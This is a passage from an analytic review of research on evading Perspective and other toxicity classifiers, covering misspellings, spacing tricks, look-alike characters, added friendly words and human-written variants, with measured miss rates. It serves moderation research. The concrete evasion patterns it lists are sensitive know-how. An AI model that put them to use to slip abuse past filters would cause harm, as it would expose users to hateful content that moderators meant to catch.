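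The character-based detectors in the table did much better than the word-based ones, but they had also learned from Wikipedia comments rather than tweets, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice between characters and words alone. The training data clearly mattered. When Gröndahl and colleagues trained one word-based design on several collections of tweets, adding common words lowered its score from 0.76 to 0.64 with one collection and from 0.69 to 0.18 with another.

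The added words left every insult in its normal spelling, but they reduced the performance of the character-based detectors more than any other change did. Those detectors had coped best with the other changes. A detector that weighs all the evidence in a text can let harmless words offset an insult, even though a friendly word at the end doesn't cancel the abuse for a human reader.

Perspective wasn't among the seven, but the researchers also tested it on the nine demonstration sentences. They removed the spaces and added one friendly word. The original sentences scored between 0.88 and 0.99 at that time, and the new versions scored between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective labelled scores below 0.40 as "unlikely to be considered toxic". The researchers admit that running words together makes a text noticeably harder to read, but they did not measure by how much.

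### Letters chosen by a program

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) used software to choose misspellings. They built their own toxicity model from 160,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a second program to replace letters in ways that lowered that model's score. Then they checked whether the same replacements affected Perspective, whose workings they could not see.

Gil and colleagues altered 136 randomly chosen toxic comments, replacing an average of five letters in each. Perspective's average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67. They counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain. By that measure, 42 percent of the comments went from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic.

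The share of comments a site would have missed depends on its threshold, though people often cite the 42 percent as the share that Perspective got wrong. The 42 percent includes comments that went from, say, 0.75 to 0.65, which a site with a threshold of 0.6 would still have flagged. A site with a threshold of 0.9 might have missed more than 42 percent. The drop in the average is easier to interpret, and it is much smaller than the 71 points in the 2017 test. One likely reason is that nobody adjusted these misspellings in response to Perspective's scores.

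The researchers also checked whether people still found the altered comments toxic, which Hosseini and colleagues had taken for granted. Five annotators judged a mixture of original toxic, altered toxic and non-toxic sentences. They called 89.8 percent of the original toxic sentences toxic and 87.6 percent of the altered ones. (The altered sentences in this check came from a different version of the program than the one used on Perspective, so the check is slightly indirect.)

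In one of the paper's examples, changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered the comment's score from 0.93 to 0.22. Few people seem likely to use that spelling.

Later work found that machine-generated examples are often worse than this. *TaeBench* (2024) collected 940,000 of them from published methods and had people check their quality. The checkers judged fewer than 89 percent toxic and fewer than 80 percent natural. Filtering left a little over 260,000. If an altered comment no longer reads as toxic, the service is right to score it low, and a study that counts that score as a failure makes the service look worse than it is.

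### Did Jigsaw fix the problem?

Two groups later scored some of the published examples again. Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the 2017 alterations in 2018. Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, a paper whose main subject is a collection of human-written variants, repeated four older examples in 2022. Two altered words appear in all three tests:

| Altered word in the sentence | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
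| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "idiiot" | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| "mo.ron" | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

By 2018 the extra "i" made almost no difference to the score of the climate sentence, which was 0.95 without the alteration. The full stop in "moron" took longer to lose its effect. Across all nine sentences, the average score of the altered versions rose from 0.14 in 2017 to 0.72 in 2018.

The other two examples from 2022 are less reassuring. One is a sentence from Gil and colleagues containing a swear word with one letter replaced. That change had originally lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.07, and in 2022 the altered sentence scored 0.55. The other calls Jeremy Corbyn's supporters stupid. Earlier researchers had altered the letters of Corbyn's name and left "stupid" unchanged, yet the score had fallen from 0.92 to 0.27. In 2022 the altered sentence scored 0.74. Ye and colleagues don't report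 2022 scores for the unaltered sentences, so readers can't calculate how much the alterations still lowered the scores.

A service could improve on these examples either because it got better at recognizing misspellings in general or because it learned these particular ones. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the altered sentences were public and anyone curious about the 2017 paper could type "idiiot" into the demonstration page. The word could then have entered the training data through stored traffic and users' corrections. The 2018 results also fit this explanation, because in the same round of tests the old alterations scored up to 0.94, while the newly invented one scored below 0.40 on every sentence.

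But the recovery was uneven, which would be odd if Jigsaw had simply worked through the published list. In 2018 the sentence with a full stop inside "stupid" still scored only 0.38, while the one with "idiiot" scored 0.94. Training on a larger and more varied set of comments would produce this kind of pattern, because some misspellings are much more common than others. The byte-level model can't explain the early recovery, since Jigsaw launched that model more than three years later.

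Retesting famous examples cannot settle this question. A better test would make the same kinds of changes to new sentences and score each altered sentence and its original on the same day. The closest to this is a set of spelling tests from December 2020.

### HateCheck: hateful sentences and their harmless doubles

A functional test is a set of short cases written to check one ability of a classifier. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 functional tests for hate speech detectors, with 3,728 cases in total. The researchers chose which abilities to test based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee complained that when people quote abuse to criticise it, "that will get picked up by the system".

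Eighteen of the tests contain hateful cases and eleven contain harmless ones. The researchers wrote each harmless case by making as few changes as possible to a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless version of a sentence saying that the writer hates immigrants.

The results for SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, show why a test needs both hateful and harmless cases. SiftNinja was 96 percent accurate on harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement, but it missed 91 percent of the hateful cases. It got most of the harmless cases right because it rarely flagged anything.

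Most of the cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. The researchers filled the gap with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators judged every case. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the case and every other case from the same template.

For Perspective they used the identity attack score and counted anything above 0.5 as hateful. These were its results on the five spelling tests:

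| Change | Example | Cases | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | "haet" for "hate" | 133 | 88.7% |
| Letter missing | "cancr" for "cancer" | 140 | 74.3% |
| Space between words missing | "Deathto" for "Death to" | 141 | 80.1% |
| Spaces added between letters | "k i l l" for "kill" | 173 | 74.0% |
| Numbers in place of letters | "1" for "i" | 173 | 68.2% |

Perspective correctly classified 581 of HateCheck's 760 misspelled hateful cases, or 76 percent. It was 95 percent accurate on the other 1,803 hateful cases, which use standard spelling. The misspelled cases make up 30 percent of the hateful cases but accounted for two-thirds of Perspective's misses.

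This is better evidence of a general repair than the score for "idiiot", because the sentences were new and Perspective still recognised about three-quarters of them. It also did better on all five tests than two research models that Röttger and colleagues had trained for comparison. The stronger of those models caught only 48 percent of the cases with numbers in place of letters. Still, a miss rate of 24 percent against 5 percent means misspelling remained a weakness almost four years after the first warning.

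The size of that weakness is uncertain for two reasons. First, a sentence whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when someone misspells a word is still above HateCheck's cutoff and counts as correct, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 would miss it. Second, each template is filled in with seven groups, so 140 cases may amount to only about 20 different sentences, and a sentence that fails for one group will probably fail for the others.

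### Why a test set can't give a miss rate

HateCheck's overall miss rate for hateful cases, 10.5 percent, is partly a result of how many misspellings the researchers decided to include. Let a be the share of hateful comments on a site that contain altered spellings. If the site's comments were otherwise like the test cases, Perspective would miss this share of the hateful ones:

0.05 × (1 − a) + 0.24 × a.

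Altered spellings appear in 30 percent of HateCheck's hateful test cases, which gives a miss rate of a little under 11 percent (the inputs are rounded). If 2 percent of hateful comments on a real site had altered spellings, the miss rate would be 5.4 percent. On a site with 500 hateful comments a day, altered spellings would cause about 28 extra misses a day at HateCheck's share and about two at the 2 percent share.

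Test cases written by researchers can prove that a service fails on a certain kind of text, and one clear example is enough. They cannot show how often the failure occurs, which requires a sample of what people actually write. Good results are also limited, as Röttger and colleagues themselves point out. Passing a functional test shows only that a service lacks that particular weakness, and the service may still fail on a slightly different misspelling.

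### False alarms in HateCheck

Perspective did much worse on the harmless cases. It was 48 percent accurate on them overall, but the figure hides enormous differences between tests:

| Harmless cases | Cases | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negated hate, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die | 133 | 3.8% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 173 | 15.6% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate without quoting it | 141 | 18.4% |
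| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 81 | 28.4% |
| Positive statements about a group | 189 | 54.0% |
| Swearing that isn't aimed at a group | 100 | 98.0% |

In the first row, Perspective got five of 133 cases right. Hosseini and colleagues had found the same weakness with "not", and here annotators had confirmed that the sentences were harmless. The cases were also clearer, because there is no hostile way to read a sentence saying that nobody in a group deserves to die.

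Counterspeech is a reply that quotes or mentions abuse to oppose it. A typical case in HateCheck quotes an insult about a group and calls it deeply hurtful. Perspective flagged more than four in five of these replies. A site that automatically deleted every comment scoring above 0.5 would usually delete such replies along with the abuse.

HateCheck's harmless cases are the ones most likely to be wrongly flagged. It deliberately excludes comments that share hardly any wording with hate speech, such as praise for a recipe or disagreement about a tax. These figures therefore don't mean that Perspective would flag half of all harmless comments.

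### Other languages and emoji

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 functional tests for each except Mandarin, which has 25. It drops the tests on reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, and changes the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet. Native speakers wrote the test cases by hand. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the total as 36,582 cases.

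HatemojiCheck, by Kirk and colleagues, applies the idea to emoji. An emoji can stand in for an insulting word, such as a clown for "fool", or turn a neutral sentence into mockery. The test set has 3,930 short statements, and a detector has to decide which use emoji to express hate. Lees and colleagues used it to test the byte-level models they had developed for Perspective. The larger model was 90.8 percent accurate, compared with 87.9 percent for the best model Kirk and colleagues had reported.

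However, Lees and colleagues had first given their models extra training on HatemojiTrain, a companion set of similar examples. The result shows that a byte-level model can learn to recognise hateful emoji with enough training examples, but not how well the public service did, because websites that used Perspective never had access to the version with the extra training.

### SASS: abuse with nothing misspelled

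*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) presents Selected Adversarial Semantics (SASS), a test set that does not use misspelling. It has 250 sentences in ten categories. Eight are kinds of abuse that people can express politely, including blackmail, sexual harassment, gaslighting and sarcasm. "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" scored about 25 percent for toxicity, and "You shouldn't think that way", an example of gaslighting, scored 11 percent. The other two categories are neutral sentences and harmless sentences that Perspective was likely to flag.

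Perspective caught about nine of the 181 sentences in SASS that the researchers considered toxic, and its F1 score was 0.08. Most of the sentences are in the set because Perspective had failed on them. In each abusive category, the researchers wrote 15 sentences and checked that Perspective scored every one below 0.5. They then used what they had learned to write ten more without checking. The F1 score is therefore not an estimate of how well Perspective detects polite abuse. Piedras and colleagues say that the low score is no surprise and offer it as a baseline for later versions.

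The correct ratings for the test cases are also open to dispute. The three researchers rated the comments themselves, assuming a hostile context, a malicious writer and a reader likely to take offence. Under those assumptions, "You shouldn't think that way" may well drive someone out of a discussion. Most people who saw it without context would probably call it harmless, and Perspective learned from the ratings of people who saw comments without context.

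Piedras and colleagues regard this as the central problem. They argue that averaging raters' answers hides the views of minorities, and that Jigsaw should either take account of those views or make clear that a toxicity score represents majority opinion. Their demand is reasonable, but it concerns how a service should define toxicity. A low score on SASS may reflect disagreement about that definition as much as failure to detect text that meets it.

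The researchers also gave the sentences to GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, with two worked examples in the prompt. Its F1 score was 0.61. The gap between this score and Perspective's is hard to interpret because the researchers had selected sentences that were hard for Perspective, not ones that were hard for GPT-3. On 1,000 randomly chosen tweets from another hate speech test, GPT-3 scored 0.52 and Perspective scored 0.48.

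SASS's evidence on false alarms is more persuasive. Perspective flagged all 18 of its harmless sentences with swear words, such as an excited remark about getting a job. Gröndahl and colleagues similarly found in 2018 that adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its score from 0.03 to 0.82. HateCheck reported 98 percent accuracy on harmless swearing, but that was for the identity attack score, which measures hostility towards a group. A site that wants to allow friendly swearing could get very different results depending on which score it uses.

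Piedras and colleagues probably tested an older model, not the new byte-level model they say they tested. The ordinary English score still came from the older model in early 2022, and they don't mention requesting the experimental attribute. They also give the model's size as 102 million parameters, which matches the smaller version, not the larger one that Jigsaw launched. This suggests that they took their description from the paper by Lees and colleagues and assumed that it applied to the scores they received. Unless English had switched to the new model by the time of their test, the failures in SASS came from the older model.

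## Experiments with variants taken from real comments

A misspelling that lowers a toxicity score matters to a website only if people write it, which is doubtful for invented spellings such as Gil and colleagues' "xuxks". In 2022, researchers, most of them at Pennsylvania State University, began collecting altered spellings from real comments and testing toxicity detection services on them.

### How many invented spellings people use

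In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues checked how many of the spellings that programs invent also occur in real comments. They ran three existing programs on lists of offensive words. TextBugger imitates typing errors, mainly by swapping, deleting or replacing letters. VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug replaces letters with similar-looking characters. The researchers compared all three with their own method, ANTHRO, which looks up spellings that people have already used.

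| Method | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |

The two columns come from different tests. For Reddit, the researchers altered only five very common offensive words and counted a spelling if at least 50 different people had used it. For the news comments, they altered more than 3,000 offensive words and searched for each spelling in 34 million comments.

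Only 7.1 percent of the spellings TextBugger generated are ones that people use, but that still amounts to 11,000, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000. TextBugger also generated about 141,000 spellings that never turned up in real comments, so a service's average result on TextBugger's output would mostly reflect how it handles spellings that its users don't write.

The comparison favours ANTHRO, because every spelling it offers comes from real text, more than two-thirds of which was news comments. But 44 percent of its spellings didn't appear in the news comments the researchers searched. Assuming those comments weren't among ANTHRO's sources, many human-written variants must be rare, and some are probably typing errors that one person made once.

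Le and colleagues also describe people stretching words ("diiirty"), hyphenating them ("de-pres-sion"), spelling them as they sound ("republikan") and using capitals to pick out a word inside another ("democRATs"). The researchers argue that no fixed set of rules could generate all of these. That is convincing for "democRATs", which depends on noticing the word "rats", but less so for "diiirty", since a program can easily repeat letters. However, a program can't determine from its rules which of the thousands of possible spellings are popular.

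### How ANTHRO collects variants

ANTHRO assumes that a variant spelling usually sounds like the original word. It adapts Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and converts the remaining consonants to digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530.

Ordinary Soundex doesn't recognise that the zero in "mor0ns" stands for an "o", and it can give the same code to words that sound different, because it ignores every vowel after the first letter. Le and colleagues' version treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble. It can also keep more than a word's first letter, and in their main experiments it kept the first two characters.

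The researchers ran this code over 18.3 million texts from nine collections. The largest was a private set of 12.7 million hateful news comments, and the others included Wikipedia and Reddit comments, tweets and search queries. The resulting table lists, for each code, every spelling that produced it. It yielded more than 600,000 variants. This total counts "democRATs" and "DEMOCRATS" separately, and most of the variants are spellings of words that aren't abusive.

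To find variants of a word, ANTHRO looks up the word's code and takes the spellings listed there. It then discards any that are too many edits away, where an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one character. (This count is called the Levenshtein distance.) If w is the word and d is the limit, the result is

variants(w) = every collected spelling v with code(v) = code(w) and distance(v, w) ≤ d.

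The paper's example starts with two sentences, one containing "dirty" and the other "dirrrty". For "dirty", the software keeps "di", converts "r" to 6 and "t" to 3, drops the "y" and adds a zero to fill the space, which gives DI630. For "dirrrty", the three r's in a row count as a single 6, so the code is again DI630 and the two spellings share an entry in the table. Getting from "dirty" to "dirrrty" takes two insertions, so ANTHRO returns "dirrrty" if the limit is two edits but not if it is one.

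Two more spellings, which aren't in the paper, show where the method can go wrong:

| Spelling | Code | Edits from "dirty" | Returned with a limit of 1? | Returned with a limit of 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dirrrty | DI630 | 2 | No | Yes |
| dirt | DI630 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| derty | DE630 | 1 | No | No |

"Dirt" is a different word, but it passes both tests because neither checks meaning. "Derty" is a plausible phonetic spelling of "dirty", but ANTHRO misses it because the second letter has changed. A looser code or a higher limit finds more real variants but also more unrelated words.

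Le and colleagues set the limit to one edit when they compared ANTHRO with the other programs. That limit allows "stuppid" but excludes their own example, "dirrrty". It also excludes "stupdi", because swapping two letters counts as two edits. The experiments therefore used the mildest misspellings that people write and left out some common typing errors and more heavily stretched words.

### Whether readers understand the variants

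The researchers tested whether collected spellings read better than invented ones. They altered toxic comments with ANTHRO and with TextBugger until a classifier no longer flagged them, and kept the comments on which both methods had succeeded. They then showed people each original with its two altered versions and asked which version better preserved the original meaning and which was more likely to have been written by a human. People could also answer that they couldn't decide.

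| Share preferring ANTHRO's version | Crowd workers | Professional annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better preserves the meaning | 82% | 75% |
| More likely written by a human | 71% | 70% |

All four results are statistically significant, although each seems to rest on only about 50 observations. The paper's abstract describes them as improvements of 50 percent in meaning and 40 percent in naturalness. Those figures appear to compare ANTHRO's share with the 50 percent expected by chance, so they don't mean that readers understood 50 percent more comments.

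Participants preferred "stuupid" to "sutpid" because it looked like a genuine typing error, and "dummb" to "dub" because it kept the meaning. Some relied on what they had seen on Reddit and YouTube, or searched Reddit to check whether anyone used a spelling. ANTHRO was bound to do well with those participants, since its spellings come from similar sources.

The study also couldn't show whether a reader would understand either version alone, because the original was on the screen. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues hid the original in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023). They replaced letters in single words with similar-looking characters from many scripts and asked people which of two altered versions was easier to read, or whether neither was legible. A simple model using only the number of letters changed and how much each replacement differed from the original letter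 was a poor guide to legibility, agreeing with the researchers' own judgments 56.7 percent of the time. These variants were machine-generated and of a different kind from ANTHRO's, but the result is a reason to doubt that counting edits can guarantee a readable word.

More readable variants were not consistently harder for software to detect. Le and colleagues tested TextBugger and ANTHRO on classifiers built from two open language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The BERT classifier, which ignored capitals, missed 76 to 94 percent of the toxic texts it had previously caught when TextBugger altered them, depending on the dataset, and 71 to 82 percent when ANTHRO did. The RoBERTa classifier, which treats "democrats" and "democRATs" as different words, missed more with ANTHRO (78 to 93 percent) than with TextBugger (72 to 87 percent). The researchers report that Perspective is also sensitive to capitals.

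### Perspective with random and selected variants

Le and colleagues then tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments drawn at random from a public set of Wikipedia comments, under two conditions that people quoting the paper can easily confuse.

In one condition, a program replaced randomly chosen words with human-written variants, without checking how the changes affected the score. What the researchers call precision was 0.95 for the original comments, 0.90 when the program altered a quarter of each comment, and 0.82 when it altered half.

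In the other condition, a program picked the alterations that most lowered a classifier's score, and the reported precision fell to 0.12. That classifier could be Perspective itself or a BERT model used in its place. The program could choose from TextBugger's invented spellings as well as the collected ones. The paper's introduction credits ANTHRO with bringing Perspective down to 12 percent, but that result came from this combined method.

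The 0.12 figure applies to someone who can make many attempts and see the score after each one, or who can practise on a good imitation of the service. An ordinary commenter usually learns only whether the comment appeared. The random condition comes closer to measuring how well Perspective scores human-written variants in general, although people don't choose which words to alter at random.

### What "precision" means when every text is toxic

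If a sample contains only toxic texts, every text that the service flags is toxic, so precision is 1 however many it misses. A precision of 0.95 or 0.12 is impossible on such a sample. The figures almost certainly give recall, the share of toxic texts caught. Read that way, they become:

| Condition | Caught out of 200 | Missed per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original comments | 190 | 50 |
| Random quarter altered | 180 | 100 |
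| Random half altered | 164 | 180 |
| Alterations selected for effect, some machine-generated | 24 | 880 |

Altering a random quarter of the words doubled the number of misses, but the increase was only ten comments. The researchers don't state the threshold they used, so a website can't tell how many of these comments would get past its own threshold.

The random results probably understate what happens when someone alters the insult itself. Suppose a comment contains one insulting word and the other words make no difference. If a program alters a share r of the words, it alters the insult with probability r. If altering the insult adds m to the chance of a miss, the average rise in misses is

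r × m.

When a quarter of the words were altered, misses rose by 5 percentage points, which makes m about 20 points. When half were altered, misses rose by 13 points, which makes m about 26. Both estimates are close to the 19-point gap between HateCheck's misspelled hateful cases and its other hateful cases. They are rough because many toxic comments contain more than one insult. This may also explain why the rise more than doubled when the share of altered words doubled. A service can still catch a comment with two insults after one is altered, and altering half the words is much more likely to change both than altering a quarter.

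The same research group repeated the random test with a larger collection. Le, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *CRYPTEXT*, present a public tool built on more than two million spellings, sorted into over 400,000 sounds. It takes in new spellings from Twitter and Reddit. A user can look up the variants of a word, convert altered text back to standard spelling, or have the tool alter 15, 25 or 50 percent of a text at random. With 25 percent altered, Perspective's accuracy fell by nearly 10 percent. (On a sample of only toxic texts, accuracy and recall are the same thing.)

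That fall is about twice as large as the one in the earlier test. One reason may be that the tool matches words more loosely, allowing three edits by default rather than one. "Stepped" counts as a variant of "stupid" because the two have the same code and are three edits apart. Unless the tool filters out ordinary words, it could turn "You are stupid" into "You are stepped", which isn't an insult.

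### Which word a writer would alter

In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked people which words they would disguise, which can't be learned by selecting words at random or with a program. Three university graduates who were active on social media read 100 hateful tweets and marked, in order of priority, the three words in each that they would be most likely to alter to get it past a filter. Their choices agreed fairly well.

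The researchers turned the answers into a ranked list of words. They then altered one listed word in each hateful post of a test set and compared the damage to detection with the damage when the word was chosen in other ways. The figures below are averages over twelve kinds of alteration and a range of detectors that the researchers had trained themselves, which did not include Perspective.

| Words altered in each post | Relative fall in F1 |
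| --- | --- |
| Every word of more than three letters | 16% |
| One word that people said they would alter | 13% |
| One word that mattered most to a classifier | 13% |
| One word from general lists of hateful terms | 11% |
| One random noun, verb, adjective or adverb | 5% |
| One random word | 3% |

Altering the word that people chose did over four times as much damage as altering a random one, and as much as altering a word chosen with knowledge of a classifier's inner workings. The two lists of words were only moderately similar (rank correlation 0.42), so people didn't need to guess exactly which words affected the classifier most. In an insulting sentence, the insult is usually both the most obvious word to a person and the word that most affects a classifier's output.

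Three people imagining themselves as abusers provide only weak evidence of how abusers behave, and this comparison used only one dataset. In Aggarwal and Zesch's experiment, people chose the words and a program generated the altered spellings, whereas Le and colleagues used spellings written by people and had a program choose the words. The table is still good evidence that selecting words at random makes a detector seem more robust than it is, at least for each word altered. However, most people wouldn't bother to alter half the words in a comment.

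### NoisyHate: one altered word per comment

NoisyHate, the dataset by Ye and colleagues, addresses some of these problems. Each of its toxic sentences contains one human-written variant, and people checked the result. The variants fall into five types.

The sentences come from the Civil Comments collection. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *Noisy_Hate_Data*, five crowd workers rated the quality of each altered sentence after comparing it with the original. As an attention check, they first had to click on the altered word, and anyone who couldn't find it was barred from later batches.

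More than a third of the sentences failed the workers' review, which cut the set from 2,120 to 1,339, even though every sentence contained a spelling that someone had really used. Evidently, a spelling that works in its original comment can look wrong in another, or look like a different word.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4 percent of the original toxic sentences and 67.2 percent of the altered ones. A BERT classifier caught 55.7 percent of the altered sentences, but a BERT model had helped choose which word to alter, so the comparison favours Perspective.

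Changing a single word made Perspective miss 142 more sentences per thousand, which is a substantial loss but smaller than the 186 it missed when nothing was altered. Whether some of those 186 are toxic may be a matter of opinion. The sample entry on the dataset's page reads "this is pretty much exactly how i feel damn", with "damn" stretched to "daaammnn" in the altered version. Its toxicity rating is 0.7 and its insult rating is 0.2. Most raters called it toxic, but it attacks nobody, and a website could reasonably leave it up with either spelling.

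These detection figures come from the 2023 preprint. Ye and colleagues published the final version in June 2025, and its abstract focuses more on using the data to correct and interpret altered words than on detection rates.

HateCheck, the random test and NoisyHate gave fairly consistent results. Misspelling the important word raises Perspective's chance of missing the comment by about 14 to 26 percentage points. This range is only a rough estimate, because the tests used different texts and probably different versions of the service. The increase is still far smaller than the fall to 0.12 or the collapse in the 2017 examples suggests.

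Two facts about the tests make it harder to apply the range to Perspective in its final form. First, the tests may have used older models. Le and colleagues ran their reader study in 2021 and published in early 2022, so they may well have scored the comments before Jigsaw launched its byte-level model. NoisyHate's scores could also come from an older model, since its retests of older examples date from 2022. Second, both sets of original comments come from collections that Jigsaw used for training, so Perspective may have been trained on some of the comments it was scoring. That would improve its results on the originals and make the fall after alteration larger than it would be for comments outside its training data.

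### Real spellings in other people's sentences

Le, Ye and their colleagues describe these tests as realistic. The spellings are, but the comments containing them are less so, because in both Perspective experiments a program took a spelling from one person's comment and put it into another's.

NoisyHate's preparation made its test sentences even less like real comments. Before inserting any variants, NoisyHate removed special characters and numbers from the Civil Comments text and dropped every sentence that contained a non-standard English word. This excluded sentences in which commenters had altered words themselves, so the variants were added only to sentences in standard English.

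Later researchers have done much the same. *ContiGuard* (2026) presents DynEscape, a dataset with nine types of program-generated alteration. The researchers started with Jigsaw's comments, removed unknown words with a spellchecker, and altered words from a list of about 5,600 that affect toxicity scores. They checked 50 examples of each type by hand. Using programs takes little effort and lets researchers compare the same sentence with and without a change. They can't do this with real altered comments because nobody knows exactly how the writers would otherwise have worded them.

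Tidy sentences could bias the results in either direction. Someone who writes "stuppid" may well also write "ur" for "you are" and misspell other words, which leaves a service less ordinary text to analyze. But a service that learns from live traffic may have processed "ur so stuppid" many times, and could detect it more easily than the same misspelling in a well-written sentence about tax policy.

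The experiments also differ from real life in using a stand-in model to choose the word to alter. This difference is perhaps minor, because the model selects words that matter to software, and Aggarwal and Zesch's findings suggest that people choose words with about the same effect. The limit of one altered word per sentence is more restrictive, since a writer worried about a filter can disguise every insult in a comment.

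A human-written variant also needn't be an attempt at evasion. Le and colleagues give "democRATs" as an example of emphasis and "suic1de" as an example of avoiding a platform's censorship, but people have good reasons to discuss suicide. When they searched Twitter in November 2021, 67 percent of the tweets they found with the word "democrats" were negative in tone, compared with 87 percent when the search included altered spellings. For "vaccine" the figures were 46 and 61 percent. The higher figures probably cover mainly tweets with altered spellings, because if the 87 percent covered both kinds of spelling in their natural proportions, at least three-fifths of the tweets would have to contain an altered form of "democrats", which is hard to believe. Negative tweets about a party or a vaccine are not necessarily toxic, and many of the tweets with altered spellings were not even negative.

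Neither NoisyHate nor the test on 200 Wikipedia comments scored any harmless text with altered spelling, so a service that treated any odd spelling as a sign of abuse would catch every altered comment in both tests. The results show how often Perspective misses an insult spelled "stuppid", but not how often it flags a harmless comment such as "I feel so stuppid, I left my keys at home".

One collection does keep altered words in their original posts. For *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) gathered 90,788 tweets in which writers had replaced letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets. Human annotators labeled 700 of the tweets and found hate speech in 40 percent. Some of the rest may still have been rude, since the researchers were looking for offensive tweets. A service that treated look-alike characters as sufficient proof of hate speech would have been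 wrong about 419 of the 700.

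## How users respond to automated filters

Perspective's trouble with misspelled insults matters little to a website if few people write them. The site's operators also need to know whether disguised comments get published and whether the filter drives people to disguise words, since it could then be causing some of the evasion. This evidence has to come from real platforms, which have published little of it.

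### How common disguised words are

The most useful count is old and covers swearing rather than abuse. For *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, Sood, Antin and Churchill randomly sampled 6,500 comments from a set of 1.66 million posted on a social news site between March and May 2010. At least three crowd workers judged whether each comment contained profanity, with instructions to include disguised forms. The researchers kept the 6,354 comments on which at least two-thirds of the workers agreed. About 600 of these, or 9.4 percent, contained profanity.

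Sood and colleagues don't say how many of the 600 profane comments were disguised, but their tests of word lists give some indication. A list from the website noswearing.com found 37 percent of the profane comments. Adding a tool that looked for words a few edits away from a listed one raised the share to 42 percent. The tool ignored dictionary words and first names so that it wouldn't flag "shirt" or "mike". It caught about 30 comments that the list had missed, or 5 percent of the profane comments and half a percent of all comments. Some of those 30 may have contained ordinary word endings rather than disguises, because matching word stems without the tool raised the share from 37 to 40 percent.

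The true number of disguises could be much higher. The tool would miss a heavily altered word, and it added nothing to the total when a comment contained both a disguised swear word and a plain one. Some of the 58 percent that neither method caught must also have been disguised, though slang missing from the list probably explains many of those misses. By the earlier HateCheck calculation, if 5 percent of hateful comments had altered spellings, Perspective would miss about 6 percent of all hateful comments, compared with 5 percent if none did.

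That count predates Perspective by seven years, so it can't reflect what people have since learned about filters. Nobody appears to have published a comparable recent count for a large platform. The collections of variants described in the previous section can't substitute for one, because they show how many spellings exist but not what share of comments contain them.

Any count of disguised abusive comments leaves out those that annotators don't recognise. If annotators recognise a share q of the disguised comments and find n of them, the true number is n / q. If they find 30, the total is about 33 when q is 0.9, but 100 when q is 0.3. The undercount is largest for disguises that outsiders rarely recognise. The same annotators can't measure q, because the comments they miss look harmless to them.

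### Warnings that let authors try again

Some websites warn authors when software flags a comment they are about to post. These warnings provide better evidence of whether filters cause authors to change their comments, because the website has both the draft and the final version, and comparing them shows what the author changed after the warning.

The Coral Project's *Toxic Avenging* (2017) announced a warning of this kind based on Perspective's scores. Authors got one chance to reword each comment, a limit meant to make the system harder to game. According to Coral's documentation, a reworded comment that scores below the site's threshold appears normally, while one that still scores above it goes to a human moderator. The announcement includes an animation in which someone puts full stops inside a swear word and the software holds the comment for review anyway. (It also mentions that the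 alterations Hosseini and colleagues had published in February 2017 no longer seemed to work, so Jigsaw may have dealt with at least some of those examples within months.)

Limiting repeated attempts matters because they would teach an author what the software misses. Coral tells the author only that a comment may be toxic and sends the score to moderators. Perspective also offered websites a small widget for their text boxes. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes the widget as updating its toxic-or-not label while the user edits. An author could keep changing letters with such a widget until the warning disappeared.

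Discourse's plugin page suggests warning authors when a comment's toxicity score reaches about 0.85, slightly below the score that alerts moderators. The warning gives authors an early chance to reconsider, but anyone who edits a comment until the warning stops will also avoid alerting moderators.

### The OpenWeb trial with Perspective

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news publishers, tested a warning between May and July 2020 on sites including AOL, Salon, Newsweek and RT. The trial covered 50,000 users and more than 400,000 comments, according to OpenWeb's *Can machines change human behavior?* (2020). A control group saw no warnings. Users who were warned could edit their comment once, or post it anyway and accept the moderation system's decision.

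Simon reports in *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* that 34 percent of warned users edited their comment and 36 percent posted it unchanged. Another 18 percent posted it again by refreshing the page or putting it under someone else's comment, and 12 percent gave up.

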